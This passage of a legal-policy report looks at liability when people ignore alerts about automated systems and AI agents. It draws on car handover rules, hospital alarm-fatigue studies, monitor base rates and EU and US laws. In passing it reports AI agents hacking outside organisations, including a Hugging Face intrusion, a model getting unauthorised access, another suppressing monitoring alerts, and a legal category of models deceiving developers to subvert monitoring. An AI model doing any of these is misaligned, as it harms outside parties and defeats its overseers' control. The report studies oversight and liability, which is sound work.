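When the person must take over, the car issues a transition demand, which under section 7 requires them to assume control by the end of a set transition period. The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that any lawful user, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand, and that the period is long enough for them to prepare and take over.

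Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), determines who answers for offences arising from the way the car is driven:

| Stage | What the car must do | Is the user criminally liable for the driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | Drive itself safely and legally | No |
| During the transition period | Continue to drive itself safely and legally | No |
| At the end of the period | Alert the user that time is up | Yes, from this point |
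| Afterwards, if nobody takes over | Deal with the situation safely | Yes, unless the offence results from the car failing to do so |

The alert alone therefore does not transfer liability to the user. The user keeps immunity under section 47 until the transition period ends, when section 48(1) removes it. Section 48(2) restores the immunity if the offence results from the car breaching the requirement to cope safely with an unresponsive user. A user who presents enough evidence that this happened keeps the immunity unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that it did not.

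Under section 47, a user who takes over driving is also not liable for an offence that results from something the car did before the handover, unless their driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. A similar rule would help an engineer who pauses an AI agent halfway through a bad deletion.

Each authorised car must also have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for the way the car drives, according to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Part 2 concerns crime, so it does not decide who compensates an injured pedestrian. Under a separate 2018 statute, the car's insurer pays first for accidents the car causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

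These British rules do not appear to apply to anyone yet. According to the notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, section 46, which defines the user-in-charge, did not come into force when the Act passed. The government has been aiming to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

The Act sets no number of seconds. The best guide to that number is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), in force since 22 January 2021. It governs the approval of cars with an automated lane-keeping system, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes without supervision on suitable roads. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). The United States does not take part in the agreement behind the regulation.

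A car approved under Regulation 157 must check that there is a driver to alert. It monitors whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and looks for signs of attention such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it detects too few signs, it warns the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

The demand starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and the car keeps driving while the demand is active. Within four seconds the car must escalate the demand, adding a vibration if the car is still moving. The car also switches off any film or game on its built-in screens as soon as it issues the demand, according to the regulation's introduction, reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines.

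If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand began. It brakes, normally no harder than four metres per second squared, and stops with its hazard lights on. After a severe failure, it can start the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or steers to avoid it without waiting for the driver.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for cars with no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. Manufacturers will have to show that the system itself poses no unreasonable risk, since there may be nobody on board to respond to an alert.

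### Which conditions an alert would meet

In all these areas, the rule identifies who must be warned. An alert to the on-call engineer would meet this condition, while a post in a channel that forty people can read might not. But the therapist, the drug maker and the sand supplier all warned someone outside their organisation, who then had a separate responsibility or at least a chance to protect themselves. An alert to the engineer stays inside the company, so at most it would help show that the company's arrangements were reasonable.

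The recipient must be able to act on the message. The doctor in the drug cases can refuse to prescribe, and the driver can take the wheel. Similarly, a clinic administrator with a pause button can stop the agent. An administrator who can only call the records company and wait is more like the nurse in *Reyes*, who received the vaccine and its leaflet but had no role in deciding whether each child should have it.

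The recipient also needs enough time to act. Ten seconds may be enough if the driver is already in the seat and the car has just checked them for signs of attention. Nobody at PocketOS had even ten seconds. A lack of time would probably not be the weak point in the records company's defence.

A transition demand can only mean that the driver must take control. A therapist has to communicate the actual threat, and a drug maker has to describe the actual risk. An alert such as "Agent is deleting non-duplicate patient records; pause it now" would meet that standard, but Target's "malware.binary" or a bare anomaly score would not.

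The rules differ most on what must happen if the recipient does nothing. Therapists in California need no fallback once they have notified the victim and the police, and a drug maker needs one only if it has reason to know that no doctor will exercise judgement. An automated car always needs one. The most likely reason is that the car can stop itself, whereas a therapist cannot stop a patient and a drug maker cannot supervise each prescription. This explanation is imperfect, because therapists can sometimes have a patient confined, but it suggests that the deployer of an AI agent should be grouped with the carmaker.

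A deployer could still build a strong defence on these rules. It would agree with each clinic in advance on who responds to alerts, send that person plainly worded alerts, give them a pause button, and have the agent pause itself if nobody answered within, say, five minutes. If the administrator then deliberately let the agent continue, the deployer would have its best argument that this decision was a superseding cause. The defence would depend on the pause button and the automatic pause as much as on the alert.

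## Alert fatigue: how often people act on warnings

A deployer that relies on alerts needs people to respond to them. Hospitals offer detailed evidence on how often people do, because their software records each alert and often what the doctor did next. Doctors override most drug alerts. Some researchers blame alert fatigue, in which people respond less as alerts, especially false ones, accumulate. But many overrides are correct, so the evidence can help either side in a negligence case.

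### Why an accurate monitor sends mostly false alerts

Suppose the records company's AI agent takes a million actions, and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful actions and 999,900 harmless ones. The company's monitor flags 99 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so it sends 99 genuine alerts and 9,999 false ones. An engineer who opens an alert has slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a harmful action.

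This happens because harmful actions are rare. If one action in 100 were harmful, the same monitor would send 9,900 genuine alerts and 9,900 false ones, and an engineer would have good reason to open each one.

Improving the monitor's detection rate would barely help, because catching every harmful action would add only one genuine alert to the 99 and leave all the false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would help much more. The total would fall to about 1,100 alerts, of which 9 per cent would be genuine. But the simplest way to cut false alarms is to make the monitor less sensitive, which may cause it to miss more harmful actions.

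If a proper check takes ten minutes, the original monitor creates almost 17 hours of work for every harmful action. An engineer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99 times out of 100 but miss every wrongful deletion.

### Alarms in intensive care

Real monitors can produce similar proportions. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive-care units at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

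Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8 per cent were false. The false-alarm rate ranged from 32 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, which is immediately life-threatening, to 97 per cent for one type of slow heartbeat.

Even a true alarm often required no treatment. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, and 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and that patient's implanted device ended each episode automatically. Of the remaining 168, only 12, all life-threatening, lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines recommend drug treatment. The monitors thus gave more than 300 alarms for this rhythm for each one that required treatment.

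Some of the excess was avoidable. A single patient produced 45 per cent of the alarms that the researchers checked, because the signal was weak in most of the patient's electrical leads and the monitor's software did not make proper use of one lead that had a strong enough signal. Another patient, who had a persistent irregular heartbeat, set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because staff had not adjusted the default settings. If the records company's monitor sent hundreds of alerts about a harmless nightly task, a claimant could similarly argue that changing one setting would have made the genuine alert easier to see.

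Drew and colleagues counted the alarms nurses faced but did not measure how staff responded to them. They also describe a death that the press reported in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Why people stop responding

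People may miss important alerts because they receive more than they have time to sort. They may also stop believing alerts after finding that most are false. Repetition alone may make people stop noticing even accurate alerts, much as they stop noticing a ticking clock.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. The records covered about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

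With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one, a relative fall such as from 20 per cent to 14 per cent. About a quarter of the reminders repeated ones the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and acceptance fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in that share. The researchers used repeats as a rough proxy for false alarms because earlier work suggested that repeated alerts seldom contain useful information.

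The number of patients clinicians saw had no measurable effect on the share of reminders they accepted. The researchers also followed six new reminders from their introduction and found no steady decline in acceptance, which counts against simple repetition as the cause. However, they cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 per cent to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

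The pattern seems to fit alert overload and learned distrust better than tiredness from a long day. But the number of reminders each clinician received was not randomly assigned. Those who received many may have had sicker patients with more urgent needs, although the analysis included an attempt to adjust for that. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which a simple theory of overload would not predict.

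If engineers behave like these clinicians, a deployer that responds to a missed alert by sending more alerts could make them less likely to act on any of them, including the important ones.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, which draws on interviews with hospital staff, also identifies bad timing as a cause. Staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for some other purpose. One doctor reported no fatigue, having stopped relying on the alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately switched the alarms off.

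### Lapses of vigilance

People also miss problems because of automation complacency, which investigators considered after the Uber crash. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin discusses vigilance decrement, the gradual loss of the ability to notice anomalies during passive monitoring. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The system that controls engine power had malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover control.

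A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which people followed a robot during a simulated fire, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a marked exit was available.

An engineer supervising an AI agent could easily develop both automation bias, because the agent is usually right, and learned distrust of the monitor, because its alerts are usually wrong. When the monitor reports that the agent is deleting the wrong files, experience with both systems gives the engineer reason to suspect a false alarm.

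The remedies differ, however. Fewer false alerts should reduce distrust of the monitor, but would not keep somebody attentive through a night when nothing goes wrong. More reminders might not help either, judging by George McGee's record with Autopilot.

### Most overrides, and how many are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of how clinicians respond when software warns that two drugs may interact badly. The pooled estimate is that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of these warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

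A doctor may have good reason to override a warning, such as a plan to watch for the interaction or the patient having taken both drugs safely for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that the most common reasons for overrides were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". Reviewers in those studies, usually pharmacists or doctors, judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. The lowest figure for allergy warnings was 63.4 per cent, while the figures for drug interaction warnings ranged from zero to 95 per cent.

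The range is this wide partly because the teams of reviewers applied different standards. It also suggests that some hospitals' alerts are much more useful than others'. A court could not apply an average from these reviews to a particular deployer's engineers.

In some settings, the ideal override rate is very high. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The doctor was already dealing with the others, or they did not matter for that patient. A perfect doctor would therefore have taken no new action on about 91 per cent of the alerts, which is higher than the average override rate O'Sullivan and colleagues calculated.

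But inappropriate overrides can injure patients. The 2020 review lists five studies that looked for harm from drugs after such overrides, and all five reported an increase. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of their 44 studies assessed clinical outcomes, so researchers know much less about how patients fare than about how doctors respond to alerts.

It is also hard to prove that fatigue caused an override. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which does not measure how people respond to them.

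Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors wrongly overrode drug-interaction warnings more often than other kinds, although these were not the warnings they overrode most often overall. If alert fatigue were the only cause, override rates should be similar for every kind. The doctors may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, or the warnings may have explained it badly. Sending fewer warnings would not fix either problem and might hide some that mattered, but stating the danger more clearly could help.

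One proposed test for alert fatigue is a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A deployer could apply this test only if it had started recording responses before its engineers had received thousands of alerts.

### When people do respond

The randomised trial in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) found that responding to an alert does not always help. It included 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island who had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that hospital staff often overlook. For about half of them, a pop-up told doctors and other staff who could order treatment about the injury when they opened the patient's record. For the rest, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not display it.

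Staff noticed the alerts. They recorded the diagnosis for 70 per cent of patients in the alert group, compared with 63 per cent of the other patients, and ordered fluids and urine tests slightly more often. But within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of the alert group and 20.9 per cent of the other patients had died or needed dialysis, or their injury had worsened. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

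At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 per cent of patients in the alert group died, against 8.6 per cent of those who received usual care. The researchers considered chance an unlikely explanation, but they chose to compare types of hospital only after seeing the data, and the comparison covers just 765 patients. They treated the result as a reason for more research rather than proof that alerts cause deaths.

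They also found that alert fatigue did not appear to be to blame, because the number of other alerts staff received did not account for the deaths. Other possible explanations they suggested include that an alert might distract doctors from more important work or pressure them into unnecessary treatment, perhaps for fear of legal consequences if they did nothing.

Other research on kidney alerts is only a little more encouraging. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 2,208 adults, found that an alert changed treatment but did not improve patients' outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with a lower risk of the injury getting worse, but not with fewer deaths.

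The alert in the 2021 trial identified the problem but included no recommendation specific to the patient. A more specific alert may work better. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues tested alerts to doctors whose patients had kidney injury and were taking drugs that could make it worse, in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023). According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), the trial covered more than 5,000 patients. Doctors who received the alerts stopped the drugs significantly more often, and one subgroup of patients did better as a result.

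These trials bear on causation as well as breach. If a doctor ignored a general kidney alert and the patient sued, the hospital could cite the 2021 trial to argue that responding to the alert would probably have made no difference. The records company could not easily make that argument, because an engineer can stop the deletions at once by pausing the agent, whereas doctors have no proven cure for acute kidney injury.

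### Ranking alerts by severity

Alerts can also improve what people do. Most of the studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that computerised alerts improved prescribing, although most of them also fell short of the review's quality criteria. One promising design ranks alerts by severity and makes the most serious look different from the rest.

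*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One displayed its alerts differently according to severity, and the other did not. The analysis covered 71,350 alerts over a year. Doctors complied with 29 per cent of alerts at the hospital with ranked alerts and 10 per cent at the other.

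For the most severe interactions, compliance was 100 per cent at the hospital with ranked alerts and 34 per cent at the other. The first hospital used hard blocks for these interactions, so doctors could not proceed, and its perfect score doesn't show that better labelling made them pay more attention. The other hospital's figure may be more useful to a claimant, since doctors there went ahead despite about two-thirds of the most serious warnings.

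The moderately severe alerts provide better evidence for ranking. Doctors complied with 29 per cent of these alerts at the hospital with ranked alerts, compared with 10 per cent at the other. Paterno and colleagues did not assign doctors to the hospitals at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

A monitor that showed "mass deletion of patient records" in the same grey text as a warning about a slow login would have much the same weakness as Citigroup's pop-up.

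### What an automatic block cost

If people override most warnings, software could block the risky action instead. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania led a randomised trial of this approach in 2006 and 2007, with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial covered orders for the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together increase the risk of bleeding. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, clinicians in the test group who ordered both had to telephone the pharmacy before they could continue.

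Penn Medicine reports that 57.2 per cent of alerts in the test group led to the desired response, meaning that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The figure was 13.5 per cent in the control group, which followed the hospitals' usual practice.

After six months the university's review board halted the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. Penn Medicine says that none of the four was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". He may have been counting the delay itself as an injury.

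The test group received 194 alerts, and 111 of them led to the desired response. At the control group's rate, about 26 would have. The block therefore changed roughly 85 decisions, but it also caused four known delays. The trial did not measure how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, so it cannot show whether the benefit outweighed the delays.

Base rates matter for automatic stops as well as for alerts. If the records company let its monitor pause the agent at every alert, the monitor would wrongly stop the agent 9,999 times in a million actions. Engineers would still have to review each pause before restarting it. But an engineer who fell behind would cause a delay, whereas under the old arrangement the deletions continued.

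Strom's trial gives a deployer a good argument against blocking urgent actions, such as an order for an antibiotic, but a weaker one against blocking bulk deletions, where a delay matters less. It also shows that a block needs a quick override and that someone must check whether the block is harming people.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

Some AI agents ask the user's permission before they take a risky action, and wait for an answer. If the user ignores the request, the action does not happen, whereas an action continues if an engineer ignores an alert about it. The danger is that people will approve permission requests without reading them.

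A high approval rate would not prove that this is happening, because it is a poor measure of whether a user can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A careful user who rejects exactly those ten approves 99 per cent of the requests. So does a user who rejects ten at random, but that user will most likely approve every harmful one.

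A low approval rate also would not prove that users are careful. They may say no because the agent describes its requests badly or keeps asking to do things that nobody wants.

To find out whether people catch an agent's errors, a deployer needs a set of requests whose correct answers it knows. It could have experts re-examine a sample of approved requests, much as U.S. Bank investigated a sample of alerts just below its cut-off. It could also insert test requests that look harmful but cannot do damage, and count how many users reject them. Response times would help a little. A user who approves a long, complicated command in one second has probably not read it, though an experienced user may recognise a familiar one at a glance.

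The hospital studies are only a rough guide to what such tests would find. Doctors receive drug warnings in the middle of other work, but they know the patient. An on-call engineer may have no other task but know little about why the agent chose a particular action. A deployer that measured how often its own users act on warnings would have better evidence than either side could take from medicine.

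### What the evidence can prove in court

The research helps a claimant most on foreseeability. It supports the argument that a reasonable deployer should expect people to miss some genuine alerts, particularly if most of the alerts they receive are false. That makes it harder for the deployer to argue that it could not have foreseen an ignored alert.

Drew and colleagues note that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a safety alert about alarms in 2013 and made alarm safety a national goal in 2014. The Emergency Care Research Institute, a safety organisation, ranked alarm fatigue as the leading health technology hazard for 2014. A hospital sued over an ignored alarm today could hardly claim that it had not been warned. The records company could reply that these warnings concerned bedside monitors, but its customers are clinics, and the underlying problem is the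 same.

A claimant who blames alert fatigue would need the company's own records, such as how many alerts arrived on the night in question, how many had been false in recent months, and whether engineers had been taking longer to respond. General research cannot show why a particular engineer ignored a particular alert, since the engineer may have been asleep, badly trained or distracted by a phone call. The company's records would also show what it knew. If its managers had seen response times double and changed nothing, the claimant would have little need for the hospital studies.

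A high override rate does not by itself prove carelessness or fatigue. With the monitor described earlier, engineers who handled every alert perfectly would still dismiss 99 per cent of them. The important figure is the share of genuine alerts that engineers dismissed, which the deployer can calculate only if it later learns which alerts were genuine. It could then show, for example, that its engineers had caught 48 of the last 50 real problems. Without that information, it would have to defend its reliance on people using an override rate that is consistent with both good judgement and inattention.

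## Laws written for AI: duties to monitor, stop and report

European law already sets out what algorithmic trading firms must do after an alert. From December 2027, a similar EU rule will require some AI deployers to suspend use of the system as well as notify others. American lawmakers have focused on incident reporting and on which defenses a defendant may raise.

### The EU's duty to inform and suspend

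The most detailed duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission treats AI agents like other systems, so an agent in either group must meet the same requirements.

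The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it as the provider's instructions describe and to keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. FinCEN similarly expected U.S. Bank's compliance officer to have enough authority, resources and time.

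Under paragraph 5, if a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay. It must also "suspend the use of that system". A deployer that gives prompt notice but leaves the system running still breaches the duty to suspend.

An alert to the deployer's own engineer is part of monitoring, but it satisfies neither the duty to inform nor the duty to suspend use. The engineer is not among the people the deployer has to inform, and the alert alone does not suspend use of the system. It may trigger both duties, however, by giving the deployer reason to think there is a risk.

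The Act's duty to suspend a system applies to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that go beyond what is acceptable for the system's purpose. Staff can therefore investigate an alert, conclude that there is no such risk, and let the system continue. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI's test on 27 June, the responders would have had to consider whether the agents might endanger people's safety or rights, not just confirm that they were misusing an internal tool.

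If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Breaches of article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two.

These duties would probably not apply to the records company in the clinic example, even if it operated in the EU, because removing duplicate files is not a listed high-risk use. The list does include systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first.

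### A stop button for the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, since a deployer can hardly suspend a system that has no way to stop. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to detect and address anomalies, override or reverse the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must then halt "in a safe state", which matters if an agent is halfway through merging two patient files.

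Article 14 also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. It does not limit the number of alerts or require software to stop the system if nobody responds. A provider could comply by supplying a clear monitor and a working stop button, even if one tired engineer is responsible for all the oversight.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so if they never respond, the deployer cannot act. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

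### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national regulator. These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital stay in the clinic example could qualify if the system were high-risk.

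*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. The provider must normally report within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer must report instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

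These deadlines are far too long to limit the damage from a running agent. The provider must investigate and take corrective action after it reports, and until it reports it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Pausing an agent should not conflict with that rule, but retraining it or wiping its logs might.

### What the 2026 changes postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

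Even then, the rules will not apply to a system already on the market until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The Omnibus left the start date of article 73's reporting duty at 2 August 2026. But it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so there are arguably no high-risk systems for the duty to cover until December 2027.

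### Does article 55 reach internal models?

A different part of the Act already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model and its infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

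The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and has asked model providers for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three of these organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

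The Act may not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never put it on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that article 55's duties apply once a company places a model on the market.

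There are also arguments that the Act covers internal models. Article 55 refers to risks from the "development" of a model as well as its sale and use. The AI safety group Apollo Research thinks internal models are "not obviously" covered but identifies at least four readings of the Act that could include internal use. Under one, a developer "puts into service" a system that it makes available for its own use in the EU. That reading fits an internal coding assistant better than a model undergoing a hacking test.

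The intrusion also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, so the AI Office could apply article 55 without deciding how the Act treats unreleased models. An identical intrusion by unreleased models alone would be a much harder case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. They add that OpenAI disclosed this one to the AI Office.

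It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report. A Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

Whichever reading prevails, article 55 contains no express duty to suspend a model after an alert. The duty to mitigate risk could require suspension if the risk were serious enough, but the AI Office would have to base that argument on general wording, as the SEC did against Knight Capital.

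### Product liability after the sale

The AI Act leaves compensation mostly to other laws. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, so each country's own law still governs negligence.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness.

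Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has that control if it can supply updates, directly or through someone else, as most makers of AI agents can.

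Suppose the maker of an AI agent learns in January that the agent sometimes deletes the wrong files. The maker could send customers a fix but only emails them a warning. If a patient is injured as a result in March, the maker cannot defend itself by arguing that the fault appeared only after the sale, even though it sent the warning. The maker has not breached the directive, which does not itself require updates, but it may have to pay for the harm. It would be in a better position if it had offered a fix and the customer had failed to install it.

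Under the directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. A customer's failure to act on the warning would therefore help the manufacturer less than George McGee's inattention helped Tesla in Florida. The patient could recover in full from the manufacturer, which would then have to pursue the customer under national law.

The directive covers manufacturers and certain suppliers, not deployers as such. But a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the directive could cover a records company that built its own agent. That would help the patient, but the clinics could not use the directive to recover the cost of their lost files, because it excludes data used for professional purposes.

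### California: a barred excuse and a reporting duty

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by AI it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise other defences, including those based on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

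The records company could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent deleted the files on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to mistake distinct files for duplicates. The arguments are close because both rely on the agent's unexpected behaviour, but the second concerns what the company should have anticipated.

Both sides can therefore still use evidence of an alert. The company can cite an alert sent to a clinic to shift part of the fault to the clinic, and the patient can cite an alert sent to the company's engineer to show what the company knew. In California, shifting fault to the clinic would reduce the company's share of losses such as pain and suffering, but the company might still have to pay the whole hospital bill.

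California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, regulates a smaller group, the developers of models trained with exceptional amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

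The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with the model itself, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face intrusion, so it would probably have to fit the deception category. The suppression of monitoring alerts that OpenAI disclosed in October looks like a closer match, but it would still have to demonstrate the higher catastrophic risk.

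SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not directly require a developer to stop a model. But if a developer committed in its framework to end a test after a particular kind of alert, deciding to let the test continue could violate the statute.

### Colorado's retreat

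In 2024, Colorado passed the broadest American law on AI deployers. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and to notify the state's Attorney General within 90 days of discovering such discrimination. Legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026. They appear to have replaced it before that date with a narrower law on automated decisions, which is due to start in January 2027. Both versions concern decisions about individuals, so they would probably not apply to an agent that deletes files or breaks into servers.

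### Can users be expected to check?

A German court addressed a related defence in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected the arguments that users can check for themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. It regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. No appeal decision appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so a higher court could still disagree.

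The ruling concerns what a company publishes, so it does not decide how a deployer must respond to an alert. It does weaken the argument that a general warning to users transfers responsibility to them. A court might treat a message that an agent is deleting patient records differently, because it is much more specific than a warning that AI can make mistakes.

Schneier also mentions Air Canada's failed attempt to avoid honoring a discount that its chatbot had promised. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Section 1714.46 now bars much the same kind of argument in California.

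### The FTC chairman's view and the Senate proposal

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also objects to treating AI agents as independent actors. He said in September that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He wants to use the FTC's existing powers and suggested that its authority over undisclosed data breaches could extend to AI developers.

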